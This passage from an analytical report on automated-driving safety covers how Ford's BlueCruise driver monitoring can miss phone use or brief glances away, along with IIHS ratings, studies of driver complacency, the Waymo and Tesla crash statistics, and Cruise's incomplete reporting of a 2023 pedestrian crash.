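The newer method uses a camera to estimate where the driver is looking. Ford's system in the Mustang Mach-E assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instruments, the central screen or the footwell, and counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windshield. This is a better proxy, since a driver looking at the floor cannot see a stopped car. But the camera measures only the direction of the gaze, so it cannot detect whether something is blocking the view or whether the driver has understood what is ahead. The NTSB cites a 2018 study by Victor and others on drivers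 who had their eyes on a hazard and their hands on the wheel but expected the car to deal with it.

### A phone that the camera took for the road

In the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking towards the windshield for the last five seconds before impact. An image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators wanted to know whether the system would have noticed if she was looking at a phone.

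Investigators tested this in November 2024 at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, using a stationary Mach-E of the same model year. They adjusted the seat and steering column to match the crash image and had a stand-in driver hold a six-by-three-inch phone. He looked in turn at the phone and at markers on and just below the windshield, and they noted how the system classified each look.

| Where the driver looked | No phone | Phone held horizontally | Phone held vertically |
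|---|---|---|---|
| Windshield, left and right | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Below the windshield, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Below the windshield, left | Instruments | Switched between instruments and windshield | Instruments |
| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | Not tested | Not tested |
| The phone | Not tested | Windshield | Windshield |

The system's gaze tracking was fairly accurate, with 12 of 15 readings correct. It failed when the driver looked at the phone, classifying his gaze as on the road in both positions. The camera is on the steering column and cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, the system correctly classified his gaze as off the road. Holding up a phone there probably raised his line of sight enough to pass through the windshield.

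The test used only one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash, and only one size of phone. It shows that a driver could read a phone in this position without getting a warning, but not how many drivers do.

### How a glance resets the clock

The San Antonio crash exposed a different weakness. According to the NTSB, BlueCruise has a five-second limit on looking away from the road, but a 0.2-second glance back normally resets the timer.

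Suppose a car warns after T seconds of looking away, and a glance of g seconds resets the clock. A driver who looks away for just under T seconds, glances at the road for g seconds and repeats the pattern will never get a warning. The share of time spent looking away approaches

T / (T + g).

For the Mach-E, T is 5 and g is 0.2, which gives a limit of 96%. A driver could repeatedly look at a phone for 4.8 seconds and the road for 0.2 seconds, spending more than 57 minutes of every hour looking away. At 70 mph, the car would travel about 150 metres during each look at the phone and about six metres during each glance at the road.

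Requiring a longer look at the road would help much more than shortening the timer. If the car warned after three seconds but the same brief glance still reset the timer, the limit would barely fall, to 94%. With a five-second timer that took a two-second look to reset, it would fall to 71%.

Few people would keep up such a pattern for an hour, but the San Antonio driver did something similar just before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He was looking away 80% of the time, but each look was well under the five-second limit and also under two seconds, the longest that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend. The system's confidence that he was attentive ranged from medium to high.

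### What Europe requires

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, already tests whether driver monitoring detects repeated glances away from the road. Its requirements are voluntary, but carmakers need to meet them for a top rating. The NTSB compares these requirements with Ford's design.

| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
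| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the clock | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone use | Not detected at the top of the wheel | Detected, including at 9 to 11 and 1 to 3 o'clock on the wheel |

A determined driver could probably still get around these rules. If a brief glance at the road restarts the three-second timer, a driver could look away four times for a total of just under ten seconds, with three 0.2-second glances in between, then watch the road for two seconds and start again. That driver would be looking away 79% of the time. But watching the road for two unbroken seconds in each cycle gives the driver a much better chance of noticing a stopped car than any number of 0.2-second glances. The phone test also seems to leave a gap at 12 o'clock, close to where the Philadelphia driver was holding the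 object.

The European rules might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. BlueCruise warned the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. A three-second limit would have triggered both warnings earlier. The rule on repeated looks might have produced another warning in the final seconds, but that depends on when he last watched the road for two seconds, which is unknown because the car stored detailed gaze data only for the last five seconds. He had gone back to the screen after both warnings and might have done so after a third.

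European law goes further than American law too. Since 2024 the European Union has required new models to have a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, whether or not the car is steering itself. The rule has applied to all new cars since July 2026.

The United States has no such standard. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. NHTSA told the board in 2025 that SAE had shown little interest but that NHTSA had the expertise to develop the standard alone. In letters in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and warns drivers early enough to limit how long they look away. It asked Ford to build the same features into its new cars.

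### Ratings of 14 systems

American buyers have ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 Level 2 systems. One was rated "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor".

To test monitoring, IIHS engineers covered the camera lens, obscured the driver's face, and had the driver look down or take both hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems, the driver also held a foam block about the size of a phone. A system passed if it would not switch on or, when already running, issued an alert. No system passed every test. Ford's systems came closest, but they did not detect that the driver's hands were busy. IIHS published the results nine days after the Philadelphia crash.

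Another set of tests measured how soon a system responds when a driver stops paying attention. IIHS wants two types of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds, the car should add a third type or begin an emergency slowdown. Seven systems did not give two types of alert within 15 seconds.

IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* rates BlueCruise "good" for attention reminders and "acceptable" for monitoring, a combination no other maker's system matched. BlueCruise's overall rating is still "poor", although its only "poor" category was safety features, which covers whether a driver can use the automation with emergency braking switched off.

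BlueCruise's "good" score for reminders is consistent with what happened in San Antonio. The driver in the IIHS test looks away continuously, which BlueCruise handles well, but the San Antonio driver kept glancing back at the road. A test built around one long lapse in attention will miss a system's weakness in handling many short lapses.

IIHS rated both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving "poor" for driver monitoring. It tested software that predated the December 2023 recall, so the ratings can't be used to judge the recall remedy.

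### What drivers learn in a month

Track tests measure how a car responds to a driver following a script. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers and filmed the volunteers for a month to see how real drivers behave with the cars.

Mueller and colleagues studied 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system. The participants drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles. If a driver ignored the first, silent reminder, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

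Over the month, drivers triggered more reminders but let fewer of them escalate. The rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%). The rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, but the confidence interval is wide (23% to 83%) because there were only 72 such alerts.

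The video suggests that drivers had become less attentive by the fourth week. The share of time around first-stage reminders in which they had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher than in the first week. They also looked away from the road more and did more things unrelated to driving. They had learned how long they could ignore the car before it issued a more serious alert, so a company that tracked only the serious alerts would conclude that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

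The sample was small, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers coded behaviour only during the reminders and for ten seconds before and after each one, so the results do not describe whole trips. About a third of the first-stage reminders lacked usable data on where the driver was looking.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 people driving a Volvo S90 with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. They measured how often drivers used a phone or screen, ate, groomed themselves or did something else that occupied their eyes and hands. The drivers were in three groups, which drove at different times because Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the project.

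| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before both updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, between the updates | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, after both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and the pattern reversed only later. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) oversimplifies this by summarising it as more distraction with Pilot Assist in all three groups.

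The later figures for these two groups rest on very little driving. Group B's 24.7% comes from a total of about 36 minutes on Pilot Assist across ten drivers. Its odds of distraction in those weeks were 3.3 times as high as in manual driving (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 5.5), while group A's difference could have been due to chance. Group C, which provides much more data, had odds 2.3 times as high in the first two weeks (1.1 to 4.6), but the difference in the last two was not statistically significant.

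An earlier study, *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), found a similar change over time in drivers who were new to Level 2 systems. In their first session, these drivers watched the road more closely with the automation than without it. After six to eight weeks, their attention with the automation had dropped significantly on the simpler highway. However, brain recordings showed no sign that they were less engaged, so the result depends partly on how researchers measure attention.

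### Does attention fall as the automation improves?

Automation complacency could get worse as a system becomes more reliable. The NTSB cites research on complacency going back to the 1990s, including work on air traffic control. For cars, it cites the Volvo study, in which drivers did more things unrelated to driving when they used the later software, which steered for longer without interruption.

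The comparison fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because Group C differed from the others in more than its software. Its members drove over twice as many hours on highways, and the researchers had stressed Pilot Assist's benefits when introducing it to them, whereas Groups A and B had heard more about its limits. Reagan told IIHS that the team could not be sure the software changes explained the differences. Group C's car also had stronger hands-on-wheel warnings than the earlier versions, but these did not keep distraction down.

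Trust in a system also varies with its design. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed about 600 owners of cars with systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. According to the NTSB, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one maker to 52% for another. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more unrelated things at the wheel. But different cars attract different buyers, so design may not account for the whole gap.

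### The case for better monitoring

Supporters of stricter monitoring can draw on the same experiments. Drivers using Autopilot adapted quickly to the requirement to nudge the wheel, so a requirement to keep their eyes on the road might build a better habit. Mueller and colleagues take this view, concluding that robust safeguards can shape safer driving. The ratings also suggest that much of the technology already exists, since at least one system did well in nearly every category, though none scored "good" for driver monitoring.

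Carmakers can also give drivers more to do, such as by letting them steer a little while the automation stays on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers whose cars allow this are more inclined to take an active role. The NTSB describes a related finding that drivers stay more involved when a system holds its lane a little less precisely, because they can feel that it is imperfect. This works only if their hands are on the wheel, and it requires carmakers to sell a system that feels less polished than a rival's.

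Better monitoring would probably reduce the worst behaviour, such as long looks at a phone and repeated glances at a screen. It is less likely to help a driver who watches the road but trusts the car to brake, because the monitoring system already counts that driver as attentive. The two sides disagree mainly about how common such drivers are. Researchers could test this by having people use a Level 2 system for several weeks, some under strict monitoring and some under lax monitoring, and then staging an unexpected hazard on a test track. The month-long studies of Tesla and Volvo drivers recorded ordinary trips and did not include a staged hazard.

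### From attention to crashes

None of these tests can show how many crashes better monitoring would prevent. The researchers analysed about 21,000 miles of driving by the Autopilot and Volvo volunteers combined, including the Volvo drivers' manual miles. Serious crashes are far too rare for a sample of that size to reveal a difference.

Researchers therefore have to infer crash risk from attention, and the link is uncertain. IIHS notes that longer lapses raise the odds of a crash, so the Autopilot drivers' quicker responses to reminders could have made them safer. But these drivers also had more lapses, and if short lapses come often enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use. The study cannot show which effect was larger.

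The ratings have a similar limit, because IIHS has not shown that cars with better-rated safeguards crash less. In its crash research, IIHS compared BMW and Nissan vehicles with and without partial automation and found no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. That is evidence about the automation as a whole. To isolate the effect of monitoring, researchers would need to compare similar cars that differed mainly in how strictly they monitored the driver.

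## What crash rates can and cannot show

The number of recalls a company files is a poor measure of how dangerous its cars are. Crash rates, measured as crashes per mile driven, allow a fairer comparison between automated cars and human drivers. But the comparison requires accurate mileage, a definition of a crash that applies to both groups, and human drivers who use similar roads.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

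Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the crashes it reported to NHTSA with police records of crashes involving human drivers. The approximate crash counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it published, and the intervals show how much random variation in those counts could have changed the result.

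| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The comparison covers crashes regardless of fault and counts injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo. The last row could be slightly low, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the outcome as unknown until it gets one.

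Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from mileage and police-reported crashes in the counties where the company operates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes, the researchers weighted each area by its share of Waymo's driving.

They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A company's crash reports give the rate of crashed vehicles, so comparing that rate with human crashes per mile would make a fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

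An estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so the study raised the human injury rate to allow for them. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The study made no correction for the other two outcomes, which probably favours the human drivers.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study also conducted by Waymo, used this approach for the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rates were significantly lower than the human benchmarks for all three outcomes, and its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

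The advantage varies a lot by crash type. In the latest data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures were 88 and 169.

### Independent checks

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tested the result for IIHS with a different method. They read the reports of driverless companies' crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. An airbag deployment counted, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

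Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a range of about 60% to 76% after allowing for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. The human figure includes only reported crashes, and about half of all crashes go unreported, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage.

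Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's page shows a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers injury crashes over a longer period, while the IIHS figure includes minor collisions.

In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The second figure is evidence against the possibility that robotaxis appear safe but brake so abruptly that other cars run into them.

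*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reached a similar result without using mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars from all companies struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio was 1. The two IIHS reductions imply a ratio of about 0.15 for Waymo.

Liability insurance claims are another check, because they concern harm that the fleet may have to pay for. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25.3 million driverless miles and found nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims (Insurance-Canada.ca, 2025). Those rates were 88% and 92% below the rates for human drivers. They were also 86% and 90% below the rates for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles do not explain the gap. However, two bodily injury claims are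 so few that they are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 71% to 99%.

### How far the Waymo result reaches

This is strong evidence that a software company can update its product often and run a fleet that crashes far less than human drivers do. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the estimated human injury rate were more than five times too high. Researchers funded by insurers also found a large advantage using their own method.

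Waymo's crash record is also evidence against blaming frequent updates for the failures in the recall record. It is much weaker evidence about consumer software culture as a whole, because Waymo does not ask its passengers to catch the car's mistakes and decides where the car can drive itself.

One objection to comparing injury rates is that driverless cars often travel empty, while a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt. In Jang's data, the car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. The airbag figure is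 therefore the better measure of how well the cars avoid serious collisions.

Counting tow-aways would mislead in the other direction. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was, although the automated car was usually the one that was hit. Companies tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

The evidence also leaves out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo's construction zone failures happened on freeways, so a good record on city streets is weak evidence about them. None of the cities gets much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo improves on present traffic, but it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive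 driver.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla's published numbers for Full Self-Driving are much more flattering than its data can support. In February 2026, Tesla reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles and "7X" fewer collisions (Shaikh, 2026, *Tesla Reveals Supervised FSD Has Driven Over 8.2 Billion Miles*). *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Drive Tesla Canada, 2026) gives Tesla's comparison groups. "Active safety" refers to features such as automatic emergency braking.

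| Group | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving engaged | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without active safety | 855,000 |
| US average | 660,000 |

Full Self-Driving's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the comparison group. A Tesla using it travels eight times as far between major collisions as the average US car, but only 2.4 times as far as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features. The safety engineer Philip Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average US car is more than 12 years old.

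Tesla also defined a major collision differently for its own cars and for the US average. It counted airbag deployments in its own cars but crashes with a towed vehicle for the US average, according to a letter from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Towing is much more common than airbag deployment. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and NHTSA found that 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. These figures imply roughly one airbag crash per three million miles. The distance per vehicle would be somewhat shorter, because one crash can set off airbags in two cars, but most of Tesla's eightfold advantage would still disappear.

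The letter also objects to Tesla's time window. Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If the car makes a dangerous move and the driver takes control eight seconds before a collision, Tesla leaves the crash out of the Full Self-Driving total.

Tesla makes a better comparison in *Article 39*, its evidence for European approval. It compares Full Self-Driving with manually driven Teslas that have active safety, separately for each class of road. Major collisions were 69% less frequent with Full Self-Driving on arterial roads, 50% less frequent on urban collector roads and 40% less frequent on local streets. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. Drivers choose when to use the system, so if they take over in heavy rain or at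 awkward junctions, the hardest miles end up in the manual group.

Even a perfect comparison would measure Tesla's software and the driver together. If the car heads for an oncoming vehicle and the driver steers it back in time, there is no crash to record. Tesla's rates could therefore show that supervised driving is safe without showing how the software would perform alone. Waymo's rates don't have this problem, because nobody in the car can take over.

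NHTSA declined to rely on a simple comparison of crash rates when it investigated Autopilot. Tesla learns of most crashes from a signal sent by the car, which fails if there is no mobile coverage or the crash damages the antenna. It also receives data mainly for crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys. Investigators found Autopilot crashes that this system had missed. Most other makers rely on customers to report crashes, so they probably miss even more.

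Evidence on other makers' cars gives little reason to expect a large benefit from partial automation. The IIHS study of BMW and Nissan vehicles found no added benefit. It compared cars with and without the automation, which avoids some of the bias that arises when drivers choose which miles to automate, though buyers of the two kinds of car may differ.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

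Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet produces little data on them. If deaths occur at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−rn).

If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(-rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Driving n miles without a death therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/n. To show that its rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, an older US figure, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

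An early estimate put US road deaths in 2024 at 39,345. With about 3.3 trillion miles driven, that is 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to about 250 million miles. Waymo had passed that by June 2026 and was driving about four million miles a week, so it probably reached 275 million in July.

The calculation assumes that nobody has died in a crash involving a Waymo car, and each death would raise the mileage needed. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. One or more of its three crashes with serious injury or death may have been fatal.

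| Deaths so far | Miles needed to rule out a rate above 1.19 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 250 million |
| 1 | About 400 million |
| 2 | About 530 million |
| 3 | About 650 million |

Failing this test would not show that a fleet is dangerous, because even a fleet with half the national death rate would have less than a one-in-four chance of driving 250 million miles without a death.

The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts each death once, while the test counts against a fleet every death in a crash involving its cars, including those caused by someone else. A proper benchmark would count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on the same city streets. Until there is enough mileage for that comparison, the reduction in serious injuries is the best available evidence on deaths.

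A clean record over a short distance proves little. Tesla told European regulators that its test cars had driven 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision caused by the performance of Full Self-Driving. By the same formula, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 3.8 collisions per million miles. Tesla's own figure for the average US driver is about 1.5 major collisions per million miles.

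### Why software releases complicate the count

These calculations treat all of a fleet's miles as if one driver had driven them, but a major software release may change how the car behaves. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research. It points out that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make real differences harder to detect.

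A single software release rarely covers enough miles for anyone to estimate its death rate. The August 2025 release, which caused cars to pull away from stopped school buses, was on most of the fleet for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the repair. At two million miles a week, it drove about 18 million miles. If nobody died in that time, the data could rule out only a death rate above about 17 per 100 million miles, which is 14 times the national rate. Even at four million miles a week, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for more than a year to reach 250 million miles.

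Pooling is reasonable if new releases are at least as safe as old ones, and Waymo's long-term results suggest that, on the whole, they have been. Its reduction in injury crashes was 80% over the first 7.1 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 82% over 271.3 million. Almost 80% of those 271.3 million miles came after January 2025, so the early software has little influence on the current figure. In June, Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% reduction through March, after adding Atlanta to the analysis.

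But a running average can hide a bad release. If a release doubled the rate of injury crashes for 18 million miles, it would cause about 12 extra crashes, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. The problem would be much easier to see in figures for that release alone, which would show about 24 injury crashes where 12 were expected. Waymo could therefore check a release within weeks by counting injury crashes, but not by counting deaths. Outsiders could do the same if companies published crashes and mileage by software version, but companies are currently allowed to keep the version confidential in their reports to NHTSA.

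### How a safe fleet can have a dangerous fault

Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance. They also repeatedly passed stopped school buses while children were getting on or off. A low crash rate can coexist with this fault because the rate averages over every mile, while the fault appeared only in a rare situation. The known bus violations caused no collisions, so they did not raise the crash rate.

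Even a fault that kills may not show up in the average. One that caused a child's death every 500 million miles would add only 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, too few to detect with Waymo's present mileage. At four million miles a week, it would still kill a child about every two and a half years, and engineers might be able to prevent those deaths with one repair.

The average crash rate helps a city decide whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries. Defect law concerns whether a particular fault creates an unreasonable risk. A company can repair such a fault while keeping the safety benefits of the rest of its system.

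## What companies recorded, reported and advertised

Defect investigations and crash rates both depend heavily on what companies report about their own cars. The public record can be incomplete because a company never hears of a crash, leaves out an important fact, or tells the regulator but keeps its account from the public. Court and enforcement files help expose these gaps because prosecutors and plaintiffs can compel companies to hand over records.

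### Cruise: a driving fault and a reporting fault

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

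Cruise said the first impact was unavoidable and the car then misclassified a frontal collision with the pedestrian as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible because it clears the lane. But this car had registered a collision with a person and had not located her, so moving could have killed her, while staying still would have blocked some traffic.

The reporting fault began the next morning.

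| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 3, 2023, morning | Cruise staff describe the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They try to play the video, but technical problems keep that part from showing |
| October 3, afternoon | Cruise files a written report that omits the dragging. The same day it gives NHTSA a copy of the video |
| October 12 | Cruise files a second report and does not correct the omission |
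| October 24 | California's DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision |
| January 2024 | Cruise publishes an outside law firm's report on its conduct |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a $1.5 million penalty through a consent order |
| November 2024 | Cruise settles a criminal charge and agrees to pay $500,000 |

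NHTSA's form required a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so Cruise had little basis for arguing that the dragging fell outside the report.

The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). It found that some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who were about to brief regulators. Those colleagues found out "on the fly" while watching the video with officials (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). Even then they did not point it out, preferring to let the "video speak for itself" (Fortune, 2024). The DMV said Cruise had shown it only the first part of the video. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had meant to play the whole video at every meeting, but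 connection problems sometimes prevented it.

Cruise treated the public worse than it treated regulators. It showed journalists an incomplete video because its leaders were intent on blaming the human driver who had hit the pedestrian first. It did not correct the story after its leaders learned what else had happened.

It is harder to tell whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. That finding calls for caution because Cruise and General Motors had commissioned the law firm's report. Ten months after that finding, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, though companies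 sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial. Cruise handed over the video on the first day, which suggests it was not attempting a cover-up, but it seems unlikely that it left the most serious fact out of two written reports by accident.

The recall addressed the driving fault, while the fines punished only Cruise's reporting of the crash. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* says NHTSA penalized Cruise for not fully reporting the incident. The two federal payments totaled $2 million. In California, Cruise faced a possible further fine of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and offered to pay $75,000 (Fortune, 2024). The DMV's suspension probably hurt Cruise much more than the fines, because it stopped the company's driverless cars in their home city, and Cruise then halted operations everywhere.

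Under the criminal settlement, Cruise also had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year for three years. Prosecutors gave the company credit for publishing the law firm's findings and ensuring that the employees responsible no longer worked there.

### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

Cruise knew what had happened within hours, but a company that sells cars to the public may not even know that a crash has happened. Ford learned of the San Antonio BlueCruise crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it.

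Both cars were sending Ford data over a mobile connection, but Ford had not designed that system to detect crashes, and the data did not show whether an airbag had deployed. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency system called 911 after the impact, but the crash data that reached Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Without Ford's help, the NTSB and local police could not have established that either car was driving hands-free.

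Tesla has a better system, but it also has large gaps. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record. Some of the other crashes don't have to be reported, but any Level 2 crash in which the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist does, and hitting a person may not trigger an airbag because people are so light. Tesla also receives a signal when a hood mechanism designed for pedestrian impacts is set off, which should catch some of these cases.

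A company may also receive data about a crash and fail to recognise what it shows. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from identifying Full Self-Driving crashes consistently. The agency believes Tesla could have under-reported crashes as a result during part of the period it was investigating. If Tesla used the same labels to calculate its published crash rates, those rates could also be too low, though NHTSA has not said that Tesla used them this way.

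### Why better detection can make a company look worse

From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, about 85% of the industry's total. Ford reported 35, and nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Yet Tesla was far from the only company selling Level 2 systems, since more than half of new cars from the major makers had lane centring and adaptive cruise control by the 2023 model year.

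The NTSB noticed that the companies learned about crashes in different ways. Telemetry, the data that cars send back to their maker, was the source of 83% of Tesla's reports. Ford listed telemetry for only two of its 35 reports. One of those came from a test of a system still in development, and in the other, the driver had actually told Ford about the crash. We can use the NTSB's percentages to estimate roughly what the totals would be without telemetry.

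| | All reports | Reports from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 (85%) | About 415 (56%) |
| All other companies | About 430 (15%) | About 325 (44%) |

This probably overcorrects, because customers, lawyers or the news would eventually have alerted Tesla to some of the crashes it detected by telemetry. Even so, a large part of its lead reflects how well it detects crashes. The remaining gap could exist because Tesla owners use the automation for many more miles, because journalists pay more attention to Tesla crashes, or because the system itself is more dangerous. The database isn't enough to separate these explanations because companies don't have to report mileage.

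The reporting order gives companies an incentive not to improve their crash detection. They must report a crash only once they have notice of it, so a carmaker that installs better detection has to file more reports and gets worse headlines, while one that hears about few crashes can comply fully by reporting those few. NHTSA can investigate how the crashes happened as well as count them, as it did with Autopilot, but a newspaper or a car buyer can't do that from the public data.

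The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes. In April 2026 it asked NHTSA to require every new Level 2 car to notify its maker of any reportable crash, so that makers would no longer benefit from not knowing about crashes. The technology is already in use in the European Union, which has required automatic crash notification in new car models since 2018.

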